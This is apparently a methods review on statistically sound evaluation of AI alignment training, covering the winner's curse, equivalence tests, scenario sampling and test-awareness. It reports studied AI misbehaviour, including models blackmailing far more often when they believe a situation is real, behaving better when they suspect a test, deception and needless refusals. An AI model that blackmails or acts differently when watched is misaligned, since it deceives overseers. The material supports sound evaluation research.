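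The winners did better than the untrained models in almost all of the Petri audits. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the winner scored 5.7 and a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, a difference well within the error. On prompt injection, the winner scored 2.1 and a mid-ranked method scored 2.5. Differences within the top half of a leaderboard may therefore be mostly luck, or they may be real but specific to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues audited four methods per failure, too few to tell whether audit scores stop improving at the middle of the leaderboard or keep improving too slowly to detect.

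In a further experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to align an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The search maximised the Petri score over more than 50 solutions, so Petri was no longer an independent test. If s were 3 points, the best of 50 equally good solutions would score almost 7 points too high, and the real difference from the released model could be about 14 points instead of the reported 7.

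### Measuring the winner again

The simplest remedy is to discard the winning score and measure the winner again. The claim determines whether this takes only new prompts and responses or also a new training run. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with each of 150 equally good recipes. If variation between runs has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the sampling of prompts and responses adds independent error with a standard deviation of 3, each score has a total standard deviation of 5.

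| What the laboratory repeats | Remaining overstatement of the recipe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2 points |
| Evaluation of the same checkpoint on fresh prompts | 8.5 points |
| Training and evaluation, with fresh prompts | 0 |

Fresh prompts give an unbiased score for the winning checkpoint, which really is better than the others. But its advantage came from a lucky run, and another run of the recipe would not have it. Five new runs would estimate the recipe's score with a standard error of 2.2 points. In a search like Chen and colleagues', those five runs would take 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with 75 for the 150 original runs. Including the original score in the average as a sixth run would bring back 2.2 points of bias.

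If new prompts are scarce, the analyst can split the existing ones, choose the best variant on one half and score it on the other. This removes the selection bias from the chosen variant's score, but halving the prompts makes both steps noisier by a factor of √2, so the analyst is more likely to choose a worse variant. *Cross-fitting* repeats the procedure with the halves exchanged and averages the two results.

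Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the winner's score without setting any data aside. Their bootstrap repeatedly draws a smaller sample of the tasks, picks the winner in each sample and measures how far its score there exceeds its score on all the tasks. They scale down the average excess to allow for the full benchmark's larger size, then subtract it from the winner's score. To test the method, they chose winners on half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The winners' original scores were 2.4 points too high on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 new records set on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than this correction. The method treats the models'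 stored responses as fixed, so it cannot remove luck in training.

The best remedy also depends on the purpose. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities. Suppose the winner's measured improvement is 12 points, its true improvement is 8, and the best variant in the search would have given 9. The score overstates the winner's true improvement by 4 points and the best variant's by 3, and the laboratory loses 1 point by deploying the wrong variant. Only a better choice can recover that lost point, not a corrected score. It therefore makes sense to use all the existing data for the choice and new data for the estimate. In their simulations of randomised experiments, cross-fitting reduced bias best when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected score did best when they differed greatly.

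Selection also invalidates the ordinary confidence interval. For the highest-scoring of 150 equally good variants, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 2% of the time (0.975¹⁵⁰). A Bonferroni correction widens the interval from ±1.96 to ±3.59 standard errors, so that all 150 intervals contain their true values with 95% probability. Other methods adjust the correction to the size of the winner's lead, since a clear winner needs little. Berman and colleagues tested one such method, a hybrid that limits the width of the interval when the lead is small, and found its intervals wider than necessary. An ordinary interval is valid if it uses only fresh data, which are often worth the extra effort to collect.

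### Scoring the search instead of the winner

Sometimes the question is how well a whole search procedure works. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for prompt searches:

1. When the search ends, the evaluator freezes the shortlist of candidates and takes a set of questions that the search did not use.
2. The evaluator splits the questions at random into two halves. Scores on one half determine a weight for each candidate, and the other half supplies the scores to be averaged with those weights.
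3. The evaluator repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.
4. A bootstrap over questions gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the weights.

SIREN uses smooth weights because a strict choice of the best candidate can flip when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a strict choice, and at least 93.7% of the time with smooth weights.

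The next table compares SIREN with three other ways of reporting a result, on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The searches were either random or run with DSPy, a toolkit that optimises prompts. Each figure is the average difference, in points, from the true performance of SIREN's weighting rule.

| Reported score | Random, maths | Random, law | DSPy, maths | DSPy, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
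| Best candidate on all questions | +3.06 | +1.90 | +1.43 | +1.01 |
| Best on one half, scored on the other | +1.48 | +1.73 | −0.37 | +0.43 |
| The same, averaged over several splits | +2.25 | +1.17 | +0.67 | +0.08 |
| SIREN | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The top row measures more than the winner's curse. With the setting Zhang and colleagues used, SIREN gives two candidates scoring 40% and 30% weights of about 52% and 48%, so it reports something close to the average of the shortlist. A laboratory that deploys the best candidate should do better than that average. The third row estimates how much better, using questions that played no part in the choice. The gap between the top row and the third is 0.7 to 0.9 points in every column, which is a better guide to the size of the winner's curse here. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences mix estimation error with differences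 between reporting rules.

SIREN's guarantee is conditional on the finished search. A laboratory has to repeat the search to learn how it would perform on another run.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Some systems improve themselves by repeatedly proposing a change, testing it on the same questions, and keeping it if the score rises. Hu and Tang studied such loops over 20 rounds, with four rewrites of the instruction per round. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. In a preregistered experiment with eight seeds per setting, loops that reused 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

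One possible remedy is a stricter rule for accepting changes. Hu and Tang compared several such rules with the greedy rule, which accepts the best rewrite if it scores higher than the current instruction. The last column shows the difference in final held-out accuracy with 16 questions, and the ± values are standard errors.

| Rule | Accepts the best rewrite if | Compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
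| Significance test | an exact paired test gives p < 0.05 | −7.4 and −12.3 points (two models, one task) |
| Select, then confirm | it wins on one half of the questions and beats the current instruction on the other | −1.6 ± 1.2 points |
| Bayes gate | its estimated gain after shrinkage is positive | −2.1 ± 1.1 points |

None of the rules improved the final result. The significance test can pass a rewrite only if its wins outnumber its losses by at least five on the 16 questions, a gain of at least 31 points. It therefore rejects many real improvements. The Bayes gate is less demanding. When errors are independent, it requires a measured gain above −μe²/τ², where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, e is the standard error and τ is the spread of true effects. If rewrites lower the true score by 5 points on average and e equals τ, the threshold is 5 points.

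The greedy rule may also become stricter as the search continues, because an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score on the reused questions, and later rewrites have to beat that score. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect, but their data are consistent with it.

Increasing the number of questions from 16 to 256 raised the smaller model's final gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points on one task, but more questions did not help on mathematics. Hu and Tang recommend reporting progress on an audit set that the loop never uses for selection. Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 such questions took a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit set would need several hundred questions to measure gains of a few points.

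### Choosing the questions

Researchers can also cause this bias by choosing test questions after seeing the answers. In the first study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight free-form questions they presented. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues had selected these questions afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), these 48 questions cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice. Later studies, such as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), often use both sets.

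Part of such a gap can be luck. Suppose two models both misbehave on 10% of responses to each of 56 questions, and a researcher samples ten responses per question. On the eight questions where the treated model happened to do worst, its measured rate would be about 25%, while the control model's would still be about 10%. If the researcher sampled new responses to those eight questions, both rates would be about 10%.

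The rest of the gap can be real, because some questions provoke misbehaviour more than others. New responses to the same questions would then confirm the high rate, and only new questions would show that it is unusual. Eight striking questions can prove that a behaviour exists, but not how common it is. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote a broader set of 240 prompts, 30 for each of eight kinds of misalignment.

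### Writing the plan down first

*Preregistration* means recording the hypotheses, design and analysis in a dated plan before seeing the results. It lets readers distinguish a prediction from a pattern that someone found afterwards. A plan for comparing training variants should fix:

- whether the claim concerns checkpoints or recipes, and which difference would matter;
- the variants, the number of runs and seeds for each, and the training step at which to compare them;
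- the prompts, the judge, the cut-off for misalignment and the rules for excluding responses;
- the primary metric, the statistical test and the rule for stopping;
- how the winner will be chosen, and which data and training runs will test it afterwards.

Exclusion rules are easy to overlook. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, for example, discards responses with a coherence score below 30 before counting the misaligned ones. If an intervention makes a model less coherent, moving that cut-off could change the result.

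The top score from a search is still biased when the search is preregistered. Preregistration protects against this bias only if it commits researchers to a separate test of whichever variant scores highest. The frozen papers in Chen and colleagues' study were partial preregistrations, since they fixed each method and its rationale but contained no numerical prediction.

In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs with three seeds, greedy loops with few questions appeared to make one model worse at sorting bank customers' requests. They made this a hypothesis in their plan and tested it with eight new seeds. The loss shrank almost to nothing (0.6 ± 0.7 points), and four of the eight runs got worse. They also listed their departures from the plan. In a later experiment, they added four seeds after seeing the results of the first four and labelled the combined p-values exploratory.

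## How can a study show that an intervention did no harm?

An intervention that reduces misbehaviour can also make a model worse at mathematics, less likely to follow instructions or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Researchers often test for a few of these side effects and report that none was statistically significant, but this does not establish how large the losses might be.

### Why a non-significant drop is weak evidence

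A non-significant drop may only mean that the study was too small. Suppose an intervention lowers the pass rate on a benchmark from 70% to 65%. With 200 separate prompts per arm, the difference has a standard error of 4.7 points, and a standard test detects the drop only 19% of the time. With 50 prompts per arm, the detection rate falls to 8%. A laboratory could therefore make most side effects non-significant by testing very little. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, found the same fault in projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication, since small enough samples almost guarantee two such results.

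### Testing against a margin

A *non-inferiority test* starts from the assumption that the intervention did harm, and the experimenters need evidence to reject it. They first choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they are willing to tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the intervention causes a loss at least that large. A small study usually fails this test, although it would usually pass a check for significant drops.

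An *equivalence test* asks whether the change is smaller than the margin in both directions. The usual method is *two one-sided tests* (TOST). Let d be the measured change in the score, SE its standard error and m the margin. The analyst concludes that the scores are equivalent if both of these hold:

(d + m)/SE > 1.645 and (m − d)/SE > 1.645

The left-hand test, which is the non-inferiority test, rules out a loss of m or more. The right-hand test rules out a gain of m or more. With a margin m of 2 points, a measured change of −0.5 and a standard error of 0.8, the two test statistics are 1.9 and 3.1, so both tests pass.

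A 90% confidence interval for the change in score gives the same result. The variant is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −2, and equivalent if it lies between −2 and +2.

| 90% interval for the change | Conclusion with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| −1.8 to 0.8 | Equivalent |
| −1.6 to −0.2 | Equivalent, although the drop is statistically significant |
| 0.5 to 3.1 | Non-inferior, but possibly better by more than 2 points |
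| −8.6 to 6.6 | Inconclusive, although the drop is not significant |
| −6.1 to −3.5 | Worse by more than the margin |

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate. The true change cannot be both a loss and a gain of at least 2 points, so at most one null hypothesis is true. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is therefore at most 5%. For most side effects only a loss matters, so a non-inferiority test is enough.

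### Choosing the margin

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the margin from the smallest effect that would matter, which for a side effect depends on its consequences. If a model handles a million requests a day, a 2-point fall in instruction-following means 20,000 more failures daily, and developers can ask whether the expected fall in misconduct is worth that. The answer also depends on the starting rate, because a 2-point loss from 98% doubles the number of failures, while the same loss from 70% raises it by a fifteenth.

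The number of prompts available should not affect the margin. A laboratory with 200 prompts may find that it can only rule out losses above 11 points, but that doesn't make an 11-point loss acceptable. It can collect more prompts or report which losses it can rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does the latter by reporting the smallest margin at which both tests would pass, which is the size of the measured change plus 1.645 standard errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because nobody chose them in advance as tolerable. It treats one of its replications, where the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, as inconclusive.

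Small losses can also accumulate. If a laboratory adopts ten interventions in a row, and each makes the model up to 2 points worse, the final model could be 20 points worse than the original. Comparing every new variant with the original model as well as with its predecessor would reveal the accumulated loss.

### The capability check in the automated researcher study

Chen and colleagues used AI agents to search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, and checked every method for lost capability. The checks used 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions. The system rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these benchmarks was entirely below the base model's interval.

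This rule is more lenient than an ordinary significance test. If the base model passes 70% of 200 prompts, its interval runs from about 64% to 76%, and a method fails only if it scores below about 57%. An ordinary unpaired test would flag a drop of about 9 points. A method with a true loss of 10 points would pass the check about three times in four. Chen and colleagues put the largest drop that could pass at roughly 11 to 13 points.

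MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten methods they reported, and GSM8K scores for seven, though GSM8K fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination). If the base models for those five passed about 70% of the prompts, each of the five drops would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

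All ten scores fell, which is also evidence of harm. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following, rises and falls would be equally likely, and the probability of ten changes in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.002. This *sign test* assumes that the ten cases are independent, but they all used the same 200 prompts. If those prompts contained many instructions that fine-tuning disrupts, all ten scores would fall together. The ten cases also involved only five base models, so one lucky baseline score could make two or three methods look worse. In the extreme case where methods that share a base model always move together, there are only five independent results and the p-value is 0.06. The drops are still large enough that the methods probably do impair instruction-following.

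The search may have contributed to the losses. The agents gained nothing by limiting a drop to 2 points when a drop of 10 would pass, and a method near the limit was more likely to survive if noise raised its measured capability. Chen and colleagues state in the main text that the reported methods preserve general capability, but in the appendix they write more cautiously that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". They also note that the methods may have harmed unmeasured abilities.

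### How many prompts would certify no harm?

For a non-inferiority test with 80% power and a one-sided error rate of 5%, the number of prompts is

n = 6.18 × variance / m²

if the intervention truly changes nothing. When each arm has its own prompts, the variance is 2p(1 − p). When both models answer the same prompts, it is the share of prompts on which exactly one of them succeeds. The table uses a 2-point margin.

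| Design | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, 70% pass rate | 6,500 per arm | 9,000 per arm |
| Same prompts, models disagree on 10% | 1,550 | 2,150 |
| Same prompts, 10% disagreement, true loss of 1 point | 6,200 | 6,200 |

The numbers in the last row are higher because the test has to distinguish a loss of 1 point from a loss of 2. With only 200 prompts and no true change, the smallest margin a study could certify with 80% power is 11.4 points for separate prompts and 5.6 points for shared ones.

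When both models are given the same prompts, the number of prompts needed depends on how often the models disagree, which is worth measuring in a pilot. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions. The median disagreement rate was 12% overall and 14% on MMLU. At 14%, a 2-point margin would require 2,164 questions. Singh gives this as the number for an equivalence test with 80% power, but it is correct only for a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test with that many questions would have 60% power, because it requires passing two tests that each fail 20% of the time. Alignment training may change more answers than compression does, and would then need more prompts. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

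A claim about a training recipe must also account for the variance between training runs. If a capability score has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, showing that the intervention lowers it by less than 2 points takes at least four runs per arm, even with unlimited prompts.

### When an average hides the harm

A study can have enough data to show that an intervention does no harm on average and still miss serious losses hidden by that average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models stay equally safe inside scaffolds, which are programs that control how a model works through a task. The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, the multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the draft answer, and the map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts and combines the answers. Six models answered largely the same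 2,617 cases with each scaffold and with plain prompting, which gave 60,112 scored responses. Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

Averaged over everything, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant, but both 90% intervals lay inside the margin (−1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3), so the scaffolds counted as equivalent to plain prompting. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points. The separate benchmarks give a different picture:

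| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3) | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

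Only four of the twelve comparisons are equivalent. The multi-agent scaffold passed overall because gains elsewhere largely offset its loss on BBQ. Eight comparisons pass the non-inferiority standard, which allows improvements, and the other four show a loss clearly larger than 2 points.

Averaging over models also hides differences. On sycophancy, map-reduce had almost no average effect, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. The study was too small to rule out a drop of more than 2 points for each model on each benchmark. Gringras calculates that 500 cases give 80% power only for drops of about 5.8 points or more. Experimenters should therefore decide in advance which benchmarks and models need their own test, and collect enough data for each.

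Even a single benchmark score is an average over prompts, so gains and losses can cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems and found a gap of 0.6 points. But 9.1% of answers were right with one version and wrong with the other, and the reverse was true for 8.5%. Reporting both percentages beside the difference lets readers see how much behaviour changed, and reading the newly failed prompts may reveal a shared feature.

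### Several gates at once

A *gate* is a requirement that a variant must meet regardless of its main score. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, worked out the error rates of such rules for product experiments at Spotify. If a variant has to pass a non-inferiority test on every metric, the 5% level needs no correction. A variant that is unacceptably worse on one metric can pass the gate only if that metric's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

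A harmless variant has to pass every test, so each test needs high power. With five independent tests at 80% power each, it passes them all only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires 96% power per test, and therefore nearly twice as many prompts.

The next table compares two rules for five independent gates. The first rejects a variant if any metric drops significantly (one-sided, 5% level), and the second accepts it only if every metric is non-inferior with a 2-point margin. The harmful variant loses 2 points on one metric and nothing on the others.

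| Prompts per gate | Rule | Harmless variant passes | Harmful variant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 per arm, separate | No significant drop | 77% | 72% |
| 200 per arm, separate | Non-inferior | almost never | almost never |
| 1,550, shared | No significant drop | 77% | 16% |
| 1,550, shared | Non-inferior | 33% | 2% |
| 2,900, shared | No significant drop | 77% | 3% |
| 2,900, shared | Non-inferior | 82% | 4% |

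With 200 prompts, the check for significant drops barely distinguishes the two variants. Adding more such checks would reject more harmless variants without making any single check better at detecting harm.

Chen and colleagues also ran searches that addressed ten failures at once, which needed extra checks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a longer version of the study, explains that a model can look safe by producing incoherent text, recognising the test or refusing nearly everything. The system therefore compared each variant with the untrained model on coherence, awareness of being tested and needless refusals. It also rejected any variant that became significantly worse on one of the ten failures.

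In the search on GLM-4-32B, an open model, 69 of the 73 rejections involved needless refusals. The highest-scoring variant reached 48.0 but refused far too much, and the best variant to pass every gate scored 21.6. The refusal gate clearly prevented a bad choice, but it was much less reliable near its limit, because a variant failed only if the lower end of its confidence interval exceeded that limit. In a second search, on Qwen2.5-72B, the winner's lower end was 1.004 and the limit was 1.005, on a scale from 1 to 10. A noisier measurement would have widened the interval and made passing easier. A non-inferiority rule instead requires the upper end of the interval to stay below a tolerated value, so noise makes passing harder.

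In the GLM search, the gate against worsening on any of the ten failures rejected only two of the 340 variants, although 135 scored worse than the untrained model on giving help with harmful tasks. Many of those drops may have been noise, but their lack of statistical significance doesn't show that they were.

### Weighing a gain against a loss

Gates cannot be used to decide whether a large gain on one metric justifies a small loss on another. The alternative is a single score that weights each metric, but Schultzberg and colleagues warn that agreeing on such a score takes long research and that experimenters may find it hard to interpret.

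The weights should reflect how often each situation occurs in use. Suppose an intervention lowers the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by 3 points and raises the rate of needless refusals by 1 point. If one request in 100 is harmful, then over 10,000 requests the intervention prevents 3 harmful answers and adds 99 needless refusals. It is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 33 times as bad as a needless refusal.

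Suppose the laboratory settles on a ratio of 50. The net benefit is then 50 × 3 − 99 = 51, measured in needless refusals avoided. If the standard errors are 1 point for the 3-point gain and 0.3 points for the 1-point loss, both effects are clearly significant. But if the errors are independent, the net benefit has a standard error of √[(50 × 1)² + (99 × 0.3)²] = 58, so its 95% interval runs from −63 to 165. The data do not show whether the intervention does more good than harm. The errors may also be correlated across training runs. Calculating the net benefit for each run before comparing the arms accounts for this correlation.

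Some losses, such as a rise in help with building weapons, should have a fixed limit however large the gains elsewhere. A laboratory can reserve non-inferiority gates for those few metrics and use the weighted score for the rest. Having fewer gates also limits the loss of power. The laboratory has to fix the weights before seeing the results, since weights chosen afterwards could make almost any mixture of gains and losses look like an improvement.

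## Does a gain hold beyond the evaluation that showed it?

Weights and gates describe how a variant did on particular prompts. Users will put the variant in other situations, so a laboratory needs some reason to expect the gain to hold there too.

### Three scenarios are a sample of three

Suppose an intervention lowers the misbehaviour rate by 10 percentage points in a blackmail scenario, 2 in a sabotage scenario and 3 in a scenario about framing a user, an average of 5. With 5,000 responses per checkpoint in each scenario, the 95% interval for the average reduction is about 4.1 to 5.9 points, which is a precise estimate for these three scenarios.

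A fourth scenario could give quite a different result. The three effects have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 4.4/√3 = 2.5 points. With only three values, the t-distribution multiplier is 4.30, so the 95% confidence interval extends 10.8 points either side of the average, from −15.8 to 5.8. Another 50,000 responses to the same scenarios would barely change the interval, because the sample would still contain only three scenarios.

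The right interval depends on the claim. If a laboratory is fixing one known jailbreak, or checking that three past incidents cannot recur, those scenarios are the whole target and the narrow interval applies. If it claims that the intervention makes agents less likely to harm people, the scenarios are a sample and the wider interval applies. One way to decide is to ask whether another team could fairly check the claim with its own scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider their evaluation representative of a much broader failure, which another team could check with different scenarios, so their three scenarios are a sample.

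### How many scenario families are enough?

The hierarchical model described earlier for metrics can also treat scenario families as a *random factor*, meaning that the families in the evaluation stand for a larger population. The measured effect in family j is

dⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eⱼ

where μ is the average effect over the whole population, uⱼ is the family's own departure from it, and eⱼ is the noise from a limited number of prompts and responses. If the departures have a standard deviation of τ and the noise has a standard deviation of s, the average over J families has a variance of (τ² + s²)/J. More responses reduce only s.

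The table assumes that s is negligible and that the families' effects have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the example.

| Families | 95% interval for the average effect | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±10.8 points | 2.3 to 27 points |
| 5 | ±5.4 | 2.6 to 12.5 |
| 10 | ±3.1 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 20 | ±2.0 | 3.3 to 6.4 |
| 40 | ±1.4 | 3.6 to 5.6 |

Detecting an average effect of 5 points with 80% power takes about eight families, and an effect of 3 points takes about 19. Ten families is therefore a sensible minimum at this level of variation. (The clustered standard errors described earlier address the same problem, but they are unreliable with so few clusters.)

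For a claim about recipes, the training run is a second random factor. It adds 2σ²/R to the variance, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and R is the number of runs per arm. With ten families, five runs per arm and a σ of 4 points, the families contribute 1.9 to the variance and the runs contribute 6.4. This laboratory would therefore gain more from extra runs than from extra scenarios.

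The spread τ is worth reporting as well as the average, because someone who plans to use the model in one particular setting needs to know how likely the intervention is to increase misbehaviour there. If the effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 4.4, the intervention increases misbehaviour in about one family in eight.

The model assumes that the families resemble random draws from the population. In practice, researchers write the scenarios they can think of and often keep the ones that provoke misconduct. Twenty stories about an AI facing replacement would give a narrow interval, but that interval would apply only to stories of that kind.

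There is little evidence on how many tests are enough. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879), where 0 means the composite reveals no consistent differences between models and 1 means it ranks them without error. If 0.251 were correct and the error came only from the choice of benchmarks, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks. At the upper end of the interval, four would be enough.

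### Two recipes with the same score

*Teaching Claude Why* directly tests whether a gain carries over. Kutasov and colleagues reached a misalignment rate of about 1% by training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the evaluation, and about the same rate with only 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas. The advice conversations are much less like the evaluation because the user, rather than the assistant, has to act.

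They then ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the models compared.

A significance test could not have distinguished the two recipes, because with 400 responses per checkpoint, a fall from 22% to 1% is about ten standard errors whichever dataset produced it. A small p-value on one evaluation rules out chance variation in the prompts and responses, but it provides no evidence about what else the training changed.

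The similarity between training data and test is more informative. A model can improve on scenarios like its training examples by learning a narrow habit, whereas training on advice to users can reduce blackmail only by teaching something more general. The same reasoning applies to another result in the paper, in which training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although this training did not target blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

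Their production models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Kutasov and colleagues recommend iterating on solutions that generalise to a held-out test. After many rounds, the winner's curse inflates scores on that test too, so the laboratory still needs a separate final test, like the Petri audit in Chen and colleagues' main searches.

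### Changing the format of the question

Even the same question can produce a different safety score in another format. Gringras gave models identical benchmark items with and without multiple-choice options.

| Test | Change in score when the options are removed |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.6 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | +4.8 |
| Factual recall | −1.0 (not significant) |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −9.2 |

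A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect the scoring method as well as the question format. They do not show that a model is safer when it has no options to choose from.

The format also helps to explain why the map-reduce scaffold lowered the average safety score so much, because the scaffold usually drops the answer options when it splits a question into parts. Gringras also tried a scaffold that gives the whole question to three copies of the model and combines their answers. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 responses were safe or correct with this scaffold, and 772 were without it. With open-ended questions, the figures were 837 with it and 843 without it. Removing the options therefore changed the number of safe or correct responses far more than adding this scaffold did.

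A comparison can mislead if the intervention interacts with the test format, working in one format and not in another. Gringras found very large interactions between models, such as the opposite effects of map-reduce on the sycophancy scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. Two training variants of one model will probably differ less than two different models. Even so, a laboratory that trains on open-ended conversations and tests with multiple-choice questions should check both formats, which takes no extra training runs.

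### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better because it suspects a test, and training can change how often it does. Let a be the share of test scenarios that a checkpoint recognises, r its misbehaviour rate in those, and u its rate when it takes the situation to be real. Then

measured rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

As noted at the start, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 6.5% of the time when it said it was being tested and 55.1% when it said the situation was real. A checkpoint with these two rates that recognised 20% of tests would blackmail in 45.4% of them. One that recognised 50% would blackmail in 30.8% and look 14.6 points safer. Both would blackmail equally often in deployment, where a model has much less reason to suspect a test.

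Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, measured how a model's suspicion of being tested changes during training. At each of many checkpoints of an open 32-billion-parameter model, they sampled eight responses to each of 444 harmful requests. A judge then looked for places where the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

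Suspicion was common after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model imitates example responses. About 21% of the example responses to a set of safety prompts voiced it, so the model probably copied the habit. The next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of responses, reduced it sharply. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then raised it again, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. OLMo 3.1 differs from OLMo 3 only in about three more weeks of this last stage, yet it voices suspicion roughly twice as often. A comparison of these two models on a safety benchmark would therefore mix any change in conduct with a change in recognition. (The checkpoints come from one sequence of training, so another run of the recipe might show a different pattern.)

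The resulting bias can be small. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, the study by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that Bharadwaj and Kirk built on, found that 3% to 6% of responses voiced suspicion of being tested. These responses refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the others. At the highest of these figures, they raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.06 × 18 = 1.1 points. If one variant voiced suspicion in 3% of responses and another in 6%, with the same 18-point gap, the comparison would be biased by about half a point.

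In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it voiced suspicion that it was being tested and 39% of those where it did not. Gaps like this do not prove that suspicion causes better behaviour, because an obviously staged hazard could both reveal the test and be easier to avoid. To avoid this problem, Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same question with and without suspicion. Responses that showed suspicion included more refusals, and this difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning but varied greatly between checkpoints.

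A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates tests from real use. The prompts in each pair differed only in which of the two they described. In all six open models studied, the pattern distinguished benchmark prompts from real conversations better than chance, but on individual prompts its correlation with voiced suspicion of being tested stayed below 0.19.

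Even counts of voiced suspicion depend on the method. Heidari and colleagues found that voiced suspicion in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model did not fall after preference training (3.4% of responses before and 3.8% after), whereas Bharadwaj and Kirk found that it fell sharply in the same model. The two teams used different prompts and judges.

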